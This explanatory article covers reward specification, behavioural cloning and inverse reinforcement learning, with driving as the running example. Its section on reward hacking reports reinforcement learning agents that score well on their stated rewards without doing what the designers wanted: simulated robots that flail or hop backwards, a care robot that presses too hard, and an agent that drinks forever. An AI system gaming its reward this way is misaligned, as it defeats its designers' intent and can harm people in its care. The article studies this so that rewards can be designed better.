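# Learning reward functions from demonstrations when the desired behaviour is hard to specify

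## Why is good behaviour often hard to write down as a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. A reward function gives a number to each situation the agent reaches, or to each action it takes there, and training adjusts the agent to maximise the total over time. The reward function is easy to write for a board game, where a win can earn one point and a loss none. For driving a car or negotiating a deal, someone has to invent one, and people who do these things well often can't. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to teach a learning system what these people know, such as recordings of them at work, a few labelled examples, or a description in ordinary language.

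### A highway drive as a decision problem

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Take a car on a highway. A state describes the situation at one moment: the car's lane and speed, and where the other cars are. The actions are what the driver can do next, such as braking or changing lane. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after an action, since nobody knows for certain whether the van ahead will slow down. These chances depend only on the present state and action, and that is what "Markov" means. The reward function R gives each state, or each state and action together, a number. Last comes the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. A drive through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on then earns the return

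R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

A policy is a rule for driving that specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A policy's value is its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task, here the sequence of states and actions from a human's drive.

With all the parts of an MDP in place, standard algorithms can search for a good policy. The reward function determines which policies count as good, and it is the part that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, singled out as hard to supply. A highway driver keeps a safe distance from the car in front, stays away from the curb and further still from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng wrote the reward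 as a weighted sum of such things:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

In a reward function for driving, each feature φ measures one thing that matters to the driver in the state s, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. A car's sensors can supply many of the features, but the weights are hard to choose. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well".

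A goal may be quite easy to state in English but hard to write as a reward function. In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng suggested that a driver perhaps maximises "personal happiness", but a learning algorithm needs happiness as a function of lanes, speeds and distances, and nobody knows how to write that function. In practice, they wrote, people often tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Conversations with engineers in industry and their own work with robots had persuaded them that, for many problems, this difficulty is a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning. They also observed that people teach a young adult to drive by showing them how, not by reciting a reward function.

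### The price of a collision

The choice of weights in a reward function can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose that overtaking a slow truck earns 1 point for the time saved but has a 5% risk of a collision, which carries a penalty of c points. Overtaking is worth 1 − 0.05c points on average and staying behind the truck is worth 0, so overtaking is better only if c is below 20. The optimal policy therefore overtakes if c is 10 and waits if c is 100. For a gain g and a risk p, the threshold is g/p. If the gain is still 1 point but the risk falls to one in a million, overtaking is better unless the collision penalty is at least a million points.

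Choosing a value for c therefore fixes how much saved time offsets a crash, and the agent will apply that trade-off in every situation it meets. Few drivers could put a number on their own trade-off, since they look at the gap and decide without needing one. Leaving out the collision term also fixes the trade-off, because it gives crashes a weight of zero.

Researchers who do assign weights to competing goals can get them badly wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined the reward functions of ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher total reward. Knox and colleagues also calculated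 the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would earn the same average reward under each function. Even the strictest of the nine gave driving a higher average reward than parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Real-world safety is irrelevant to one of the nine, which came from a racing video game, but not to the other eight.

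Designers who set a low penalty for crashing have a possible defence. An agent drives terribly early in training, and if the penalty were set at its true value, the agent might correctly learn that never moving is best. A low penalty keeps it practising. Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem and should not change how the task is defined, because a designer can start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right, but it assumes that someone knows the true value.

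One way to put the parts of a driving reward on a common scale is to convert them to money. The US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a small change in the risk of death has an official price. The penalties for breaking traffic law are harder to convert because they include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and occasionally time in prison. Even progress towards the destination is hard to reward well. If every kilometre earns the same reward, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores as well as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather have the cancellations for their own commutes, as would most people, but a reward per kilometre doesn't capture that preference.

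### Qualities with no ready measurement

Much of what people want from a driver can't be measured directly, unlike speed, distance and collisions. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like. The car stops in good time, so the record of positions and speeds shows no fault, but the passenger was briefly afraid that the driver had not seen the obstacle. To account for this fear, a designer needs a proxy reward, a signal used during training in place of the reward the designer really has in mind. Passenger ratings could serve as the proxy, but self-reports are biased and a questionnaire after every ride is a nuisance. The designer could instead track whether the passenger books again, but that depends on many things besides braking.

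Style is even harder to specify. Someone who asks for a "versatile" negotiator may well recognise one but have no way to measure versatility. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about gait and posture. In its example, a user wants a four-legged robot to trot, but the robot earns its reward for forward motion by pulling itself along on its front legs while its hind legs drag.

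A quality is easier to recognise than to define, but people do not always agree on whether they see it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a study in which two co-authors watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each robot had done its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected, which the paper calls naturalness. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on completion but only 0.54 on naturalness. With two raters the study is very small, but the gap suggests that for some qualities there may be no single reward function to write down, because the people who care about the quality partly disagree on what it is.

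### Goals that no reward on single steps can express

Even if every quality could be measured and everyone agreed on the weights, some tasks in some environments could not be expressed by the usual kind of reward function, which depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on the history before them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this, treating a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies share the highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a strictly lower one. The paper tests the reward hypothesis for this kind of reward. Many researchers have assumed this hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

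One example is a robot on a grid whose state is its position and whose task is "always move in the same direction". Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows why no reward function can make only these four optimal. In an MDP, the best actions in a state do not depend on what the agent does elsewhere, and a policy is optimal exactly when it picks one of the best actions in every state. If "always up" and "always right" are both optimal, then up and right are both among the best moves in every cell. A zigzag that uses up in some cells and right in others is therefore also optimal, although the task forbids it. The same argument rules out a reward function that makes only a random policy optimal. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then so is playing rock every time.

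A penalty for changing direction can express the task if the state also records the robot's previous move, so the limit depends on what the designer counts as part of the state. Including the whole history would remove many such obstacles, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, which is one reason Abel and colleagues considered only rewards without memory. Another option is to use several reward signals at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some multidimensional reward function.

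Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked how many of these sets a reward function could express. The share was below 100% in nearly every setting, and it dropped as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not just contrived exceptions, at least among random tasks. But people do not choose their goals at random, so the experiment does not show how many of the goals people have for a car are inexpressible.

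Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. But its input is the list of acceptable policies, and a designer who could write out that list would probably not need help finding a reward function. Another of their theorems matters more in practice. It shows that a task may be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. For example, a reward function that is exactly right for one road network can be wrong for another, and in some cases no reward function suits both.

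### Reward hacking, and what tuning can do about it

Reward hacking happens when an agent scores highly on the stated reward but fails to do what the reward's designer wanted. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the agent is at fault, when the agent has only optimised the function someone gave it.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows that unnatural movement can earn high reward in HumanoidBench, a benchmark in which a simulated human-shaped robot has to walk, crawl and perform other tasks. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the robots flailed and raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the training algorithm was responsible, the researchers wrote two simple movement scripts that involved no learning. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable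 reward, so the fault lay in the reward function. Such flaws can be more serious in other settings. In a simulated care task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The obvious remedy is trial and error, which means looking at the bad behaviour, correcting the reward function and training again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22 of 24 practitioners surveyed (92%) had refined their most recent reward function this way. The respondents came from two large companies and two American research universities, and all had designed a reward function within the past year.

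That 92% is now cited alongside a second figure, as when Sadikoglu and colleagues write that 92% of practitioners tune rewards by hand and that 89% report suboptimal rewards. The 89% does not appear in the original survey, which asked whether people had seen suboptimal behaviour after training their agent and let them choose more than one answer. Seven had found the agent exploiting a loophole in the reward. Thirteen had seen performance level off too low and changed the reward, and eleven had seen the same and changed the learning algorithm or its settings. Four had seen nothing wrong, so 20 of the 24 respondents, or 83%, had seen some suboptimal behaviour. The 89% matches 31 of the 35 answers chosen, so somebody probably counted answers as people. The question was also about the agent's behaviour, which can be suboptimal for reasons unrelated to the reward. The figure that bears most directly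 on reward hacking is the number who found a loophole, which is much lower, at seven of 24.

Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that tuning by trial and error had already removed them. The failures that remain after tuning are subtler, as an experiment by Booth and colleagues shows.

In one study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, had an hour to work on a toy problem. An agent lives for 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The designer chooses a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. One participant gave the last state 1 because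 it was best and the first −1 because it was worst. They considered thirst worse than hunger, so they gave "only hungry" 0.3 and "only thirsty" −0.35. These rewards rank the states sensibly, but the agent maximises its total reward. It can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking, while a trip to the food risks thirst and a walk back at −1 a step. The optimal policy under these rewards is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

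In all, 83% of participants judged states one at a time in this way, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up. The results depended heavily on the layout. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final reward functions made the right behaviour optimal, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. A designer who had watched the agent only in the easy layout would have seen nothing to correct, yet 53% of the submissions failed to encode the task in general.

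Repeated tuning can also overfit a reward function to the learning algorithm and settings used to test it. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. People also overfit their reward functions. Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had passed over an earlier attempt that did clearly better under at least one standard learning algorithm. One of them discarded a reward function that scored about 138,000 on the true measure with one such algorithm and submitted another that scored about 1,000.

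The participants spent one hour on one toy problem, and an engineer with months to work would surely do better. But the participants could check their agents against a written measure of true success, which most designers lack and nobody has for driving well. Many researchers now have a language model write and revise the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the resulting functions typically far outperform those that people write. It also found diminishing returns from further rounds of revision, probably because most revisions only adjust the coefficients of a weighted sum. In the same study, higher scores did not reliably produce the behaviour that the designers intended.

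A person who can drive but cannot write down the reward function can still demonstrate driving. A learner can copy the demonstrations by predicting what the driver would do in each state. Alternatively, it can use them to infer a reward function, including the missing weights, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

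## When is it enough to copy the demonstrations?

The simplest way to learn from a recorded drive is to predict the driver's actions without trying to infer the reasons for them. This method, called behavioural cloning, treats driving as an ordinary prediction problem. A person drives while a computer records pairs of states and actions, such as a camera image and the steering angle at that moment. A learning algorithm then searches a set of candidate policies for the one whose predictions best match the recorded actions. The chosen policy steers the car by outputting a steering angle for each new camera image. No step uses a reward function. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model on answers that people wrote is the same procedure, with words as the actions.

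### Five minutes of human driving

The classic example is ALVINN, a neural network (a function with many weights that training adjusts to fit examples) that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Later papers usually cite *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) as the origin of behavioural cloning, but its network learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than from a person's driving. Each image was paired with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

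Two years later, a new version did copy a human driver, as Pomerleau describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 outputs, ranging from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, training adjusted the weights so that the output for each image matched the person's steering direction. After about five minutes, the network could steer by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on parts of the road it had not seen.

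Copying alone would probably not have worked. A competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. Once the car drifts a little to one side, the network receives images unlike any in its training data. Pomerleau therefore used software to shift each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and calculated how the steering should change for each shifted view. He could create these examples of recovery with geometry because the right correction in lane keeping is easy to calculate, which isn't true of most tasks people want to teach a robot.

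### How errors compound

Suppose that a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in the kinds of states that the demonstrator visits. The task lasts T steps, called the horizon. Let ε be 1% and T be 100. If each mistake loses the car one step and it then recovers, the policy loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average.

Now suppose that the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, and it loses every step from then on. Step t goes well only if the policy has made no mistake up to and including that step, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The average number of lost steps is

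(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

When ε is small, the chance of a mistake by step t is roughly tε, and adding this up over all the steps gives about εT²/2. The loss therefore grows with the square of the horizon. At an error rate of 0.1%, for example, a drive of 100 steps loses 4.9 steps on average and a drive of 200 steps loses 18.8, nearly four times as many. (The growth slows once a crash is almost certain, since a drive can't lose more steps than it has.)

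Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a general version of this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the cloned policy's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. In some problems the extra cost does grow with T², so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. The bound describes the worst case, and a policy whose mistakes are easy to correct will do much better.

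### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

The error rate ε measures how often the policy errs in the states the demonstrator visits, but a mistake takes the policy outside those states. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed also collecting data in the states the policy reaches after a mistake. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with ordinary cloning. It then runs the cloned policy, records the states it reaches, and asks the demonstrator what they would have done in each one. It adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats.

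DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner reaches. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. If the car is in a ditch that the demonstrator couldn't drive out of, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger can teach a policy to correct a drift towards the ditch, but more labels won't teach it a recovery that the demonstrator couldn't make.

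Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A human supplied the correct steering for each image. Plain cloning did not improve as the human recorded more laps, because the laps were all much alike and none showed a recovery. DAgger collected about 1,000 labels per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off. In a second test, on the platform game Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data didn't show what to do right next to one.

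The kart steers five times a second, so 15 rounds of labels correspond to about 50 minutes of play. That isn't much, but the human has to be available after every round and has to say how they would steer in a drive they aren't controlling. For Super Mario Bros., which took 20 rounds of 5,000 labels, the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state rather than a person. On a real road, someone also has to let a half-trained policy make its mistakes in traffic.

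### When longer tasks need no more demonstrations

For years the T² bound was a standard argument for querying the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can avoid the penalty for long horizons without any queries, under these conditions:

- Training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action, so the loss is large when the policy considers that action unlikely.
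- The set Π of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's own policy.
- The complexity of Π, measured by log|Π| when the set is finite, does not grow with the horizon. This usually holds if the same parameters choose the action at every step.
- The total reward for one run of the task lies between 0 and some number R that does not depend on the horizon.

If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy cloned from n demonstrations falls short of the demonstrator's value by at most

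8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

This formula does not include the horizon, T. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most a tenth of R, whether a drive lasts 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1 point, the fourth condition fails because R equals T, but the shortfall grows only in proportion to T, not T².

The proof counts whole drives instead of single steps. It uses the chance that the clone departs from the demonstrator's choices anywhere along a drive. This chance is the same whichever of them is driving, because both pass through the same states up to the first departure. A drive with a departure loses at most R in reward, and the number of demonstrations needed to make such drives rare depends on the number of candidate policies, not on the length of the drive. This is consistent with the older T²ε bound. In that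 bound's worst case, mistakes are spread thinly, so that most drives contain one (63% in the example with the ditch). Under the four conditions, enough demonstrations rule that case out.

A demonstrator who varies their actions at random is harder to copy. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n, and if rewards arrive at every step, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that, in both settings, no method that queries the demonstrator beats cloning for every set of policies that meets their conditions. But they also construct special cases in which querying helps a great deal, such as when the demonstrator's first move is very hard to copy but the second can make up for a bad first one.

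Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. The gap between clone and demonstrator barely changed for the walker and shrank slightly in the game. The gap grew in a third task, which involved closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the third condition, because longer sequences need a more complex policy. All the demonstrators were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its demonstrator. This guarantees the second condition, which nobody can guarantee when the demonstrator is a human driver.

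### Where the guarantee breaks down

A human demonstrator sees, hears and remembers things that a robot's cameras miss, so the robot may have no policy that matches the human's. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case. They compared the robot's distribution over whole runs of the task with the demonstrator's, and measured error by the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Even if some candidate policy is close to the demonstrator, cloning with the logarithmic loss can pick one whose error is larger than the closest candidate's by a factor that grows with the horizon. The same is true of any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including methods that query the demonstrator. Another kind of estimator avoids this growth but is impractical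 to compute. For one simple class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can do much better unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false.

Continuous actions are another obstacle. A steering angle can take any value, so a clone will almost never match it exactly, and the guarantee of Foster and colleagues needs a closer match than is possible here. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a clone's error when it runs can exceed its error on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even when the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the machine settles by itself after a disturbance. Their proof uses two machines that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. The correction that steadies one destabilises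 the other, so a learner that copies the correction may make things worse. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually beat every learned policy. Inferring a reward from the same recordings does not help unless the learner can also try actions in the environment.

The result covers smooth clones whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Many robots that learn from demonstrations now use other kinds of policy. With action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them into an action step by step. Researchers usually use diffusion policies because people do the same task in different ways, and an average of two good ways can be bad. ALVINN had a related problem at forks in the road, where its output could swing between the two branches.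 In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, a diffusion policy did better than simple cloning, and chunking improved it further, even though the demonstrator had only one way of doing the task.

Varied data also helps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough and the demonstrator's corrections keep the machine stable, which fits Pomerleau's experience with the shifted images. Another option is to divide the range of each action into bins and predict the bin. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that the loss then grows at most with the square of the horizon if the system is stable and the policies are smooth enough. Some dependence on the horizon may be unavoidable with continuous actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025)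 argues that large errors at a few moments can make a system unstable, however accurate the policy is afterwards.

When the demonstrations are noisy, there is again a reason to query the demonstrator. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a demonstrator whose intended action is replaced by a random one with probability η at each step, and a learner that should do as well as the demonstrator would without these slips. Once η exceeds roughly 1/T, where T is the horizon, the number of recordings the learner needs grows exponentially with T. If η is 10%, only about one 100-step recording in 38,000 is free of slips. If the learner can ask the noisy demonstrator about the states the learner reaches, the number of rounds grows no faster than T². Their general result assumes that the learner knows how the noise works, but the learner doesn't need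 this knowledge if the demonstrator's intended behaviour is deterministic and the noise is not too strong.

These are mostly worst-case results, so they do not imply that a particular robot will fail. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also has continuous actions, and policies cloned from demonstrations of it performed well over 500 steps. The theory does provide three warning signs: a demonstrator who knows more than the learner can observe, a machine that is easy to destabilise, and long recordings with frequent mistakes.

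### What a cloned policy lacks

All these guarantees compare the learner with the demonstrator in the environment where the demonstrator worked. That is enough if the demonstrator performs well enough and the environment will stay the same, and cloning is then probably the better choice. It doesn't need a reward function, which the designer could get wrong or the learner could hack. It also avoids learning by trial and error, and Foster and colleagues note that imitation often needs less data than reinforcement learning and trains more stably. The case for cloning is strongest for short tasks in which small mistakes are easy to correct.

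A cloned policy has no criterion for ranking behaviour that the demonstrator never showed. If a driver never leaves the road in the recordings, the clone will assign a very low probability to swerving onto the verge to avoid a child, and an equally low one to swerving to read a text message. A low probability only means that an action is rare, so it can't be used to tell whether the action is bad. Language models need a similar distinction. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning on demonstrations as teaching a model to imitate, and a later stage, which uses people's choices between answers, as teaching it to tell better from worse.

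For the same reason, cloning offers no principled way to do better than the demonstrator. A learner can sometimes average out random slips, as in the setting of Sriraman and colleagues. But if the driver always brakes too late, late braking counts as correct in training, and a more accurate clone will brake late more reliably.

A change in the environment is a problem for copying even when the demonstrator is perfect. Pomerleau pointed out in 1989 that changing the angle of the van's camera would require an entirely new set of road images. A heavier van would also require new demonstrations, because it needs more room to stop and the existing recordings show only when the driver braked in the old van. The driver's priorities would stay the same, so someone who knew how the driver weighs safety against speed could work out when to brake in the heavier van.

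## How can a reward function be inferred from what a demonstrator does?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to infer a driver's priorities from recorded drives. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes a problem in which the learner is given every part of a Markov decision process except the reward function, along with the demonstrator's policy or at least some recordings of it in use. Assuming that this policy is optimal, the learner must find the reward function that the demonstrator is maximising.

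### What a choice reveals

In the slow truck example, overtaking saves time worth 1 point but risks a collision that loses c points. A driver who stays behind the truck when the risk is 5% shows that c is at least 20, since otherwise overtaking would be worth more on average. If the same driver overtakes when the risk is 1%, c is at most 100. Each choice sets one bound on c, and more choices narrow the range.

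The same reasoning works for a whole policy. If the demonstrator is optimal, then in every state the demonstrator's action must be worth at least as much as any other action, counting all the rewards that follow if the demonstrator carries on as usual afterwards. For a finite number of states, Ng and Russell wrote this condition as

(P\* − Pₐ)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Here R is a list of the unknown rewards, one for each state. P\* is the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, Pₐ is the same table for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP\*)⁻¹R lists the expected discounted reward from each state onwards under the demonstrator's policy, so the condition compares the values of the states that two actions lead to. The inequalities are linear in R, so linear programming, a standard technique, can efficiently search the reward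 functions that satisfy them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, because it makes every policy equally good, and usually many less trivial reward functions satisfy them too. Ng and Russell therefore added two criteria for choosing among them. They favoured reward functions under which the demonstrator's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards so that most states would get none. These criteria are sensible, but they add no evidence about the demonstrator. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents three algorithms that use this approach. Two need the demonstrator's complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of recordings, which is more realistic.

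### Is a reward function a better description than a policy?

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts two reasons Ng and Russell wanted the reward function. They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that perform well. For building agents, they favoured learning the reward function over simply copying the policy because the reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior". Abbeel and Ng added that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Since this presupposition could be wrong, it is worth checking whether rewards are compact and whether they transfer.

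A reward function can be more compact than a policy. One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 cells. A policy for this grid, written as a table, lists 16,384 moves, while the reward function had 64 weights, of which typically only about six were above zero. But working out the moves from the reward function also requires the transition probabilities and planning. In other tasks, the policy is simpler. For example, "steer towards the middle of the lane" is a short rule, and a reward function that produced it would hardly be shorter.

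How much a learner gains therefore depends on the task. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) reports an experiment in a simple environment with a needlessly complicated demonstrator, a three-layer neural network trained to imitate a much simpler policy. Behavioural cloning struggled with the large set of candidate networks. A method that relied on the environment's simple structure did much better, because its data requirements don't depend on how complex the demonstrator's policy is.

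When the environment changes, as with the heavier van, a learner that has the reward function can recompute the best policy without new demonstrations. This is an advantage over imitation, although *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) acknowledges that imitation is easier, both in computation and in data. Economists have also long inferred preferences from sequences of choices to predict behaviour under new conditions. Denmark taxes new cars very heavily and has rarely changed the rate much, so past data can't show what people would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of other taxes. Gillingham's team predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most Danes, raise tax revenue from cars and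 reduce carbon emissions. Testing this would require a change in Danish tax law.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) inferred a reward function from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy learned by imitation, which had been nearly optimal on the intact robot, failed to move the altered one forwards and scored −58.8. When they trained a new policy on the inferred reward, the robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The inferred reward transferred much better than the imitated policy, but it was still a poor substitute for the true reward, which produced a score of 315.5.

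This worked only when the inferred reward depended on the state alone. In another test, Fu and colleagues moved the wall in a small maze. Reward functions that could also depend on the action rewarded the agent for taking its old path, which the wall now blocked. Such a reward function can explain the demonstrations by rewarding whatever the demonstrator did, in which case it has no advantage over a copied policy.

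An inferred reward can transfer to a new environment, but it may not, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour and they can disagree in the new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how demonstrators behave, an inferred reward is not guaranteed to transfer to new transition probabilities. One remedy is to watch demonstrators with the same priorities in at least two sufficiently different environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives precise conditions for this remedy. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of demonstrations needed by choosing which environments to use.

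Inferring the exact reward is less useful if the environment stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) considers demonstrators who choose better actions with higher probability, according to a fixed formula. It proves that, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor don't change, every reward function that fits such a demonstrator gives the same difference in value between any two policies. A cloned policy's action probabilities are enough to construct one of these reward functions. So cloning can rank behaviour, but only by assuming that the actions a demonstrator rarely takes are worse.

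### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way to use IRL that works even if the learner never finds the true reward function. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), as in their driving example. The designer supplies the features, each with a value between 0 and 1, but the true weights w\* are unknown.

The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of these features that it produces on average:

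μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The letter E stands for the average over many drives, and μ(π) has one entry per feature. If a feature equals 1 whenever the car is in the right lane, its entry measures how much time the car spends there under the policy. A learner can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging the feature totals over the recorded drives.

Since the weights are the same at every step, they can come outside the average, and the value of a policy is simply w·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value, whatever the weights are. Now suppose that they are only close, with a distance of at most ε between μ(π) and μ_E. The difference in value between the demonstrator and the learner is then

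|w\*·μ_E − w\*·μ(π)|
= |w\*·(μ_E − μ(π))|
≤ ‖w\*‖ × ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the length of a vector. The third line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which w·v is at most the length of w times the length of v. It also uses Abbeel and Ng's assumption that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the length of w\* is at most 1. The assumption only sets the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

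The learner doesn't need to know w\*, because the argument doesn't depend on its value. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal either, because the guarantee compares the learner with the demonstrator and not with the best possible driver. But the difference is at most ε in both directions, so a learner that matches the totals, like a clone, can't do much better than the demonstrator. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest discrepancy in any state.

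### The projection algorithm

The remaining problem is to find a policy with the right totals. The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms, the projection method, keeps track of a point m, which is the closest it has come so far to μ_E:

1. Start with any policy and set m to its feature expectations.
2. Set the weights to w = μ_E − m. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), and work out its feature expectations.
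4. Draw a line from m through the new policy's feature expectations, move m to the point on this line nearest to μ_E, and go back to step 2.

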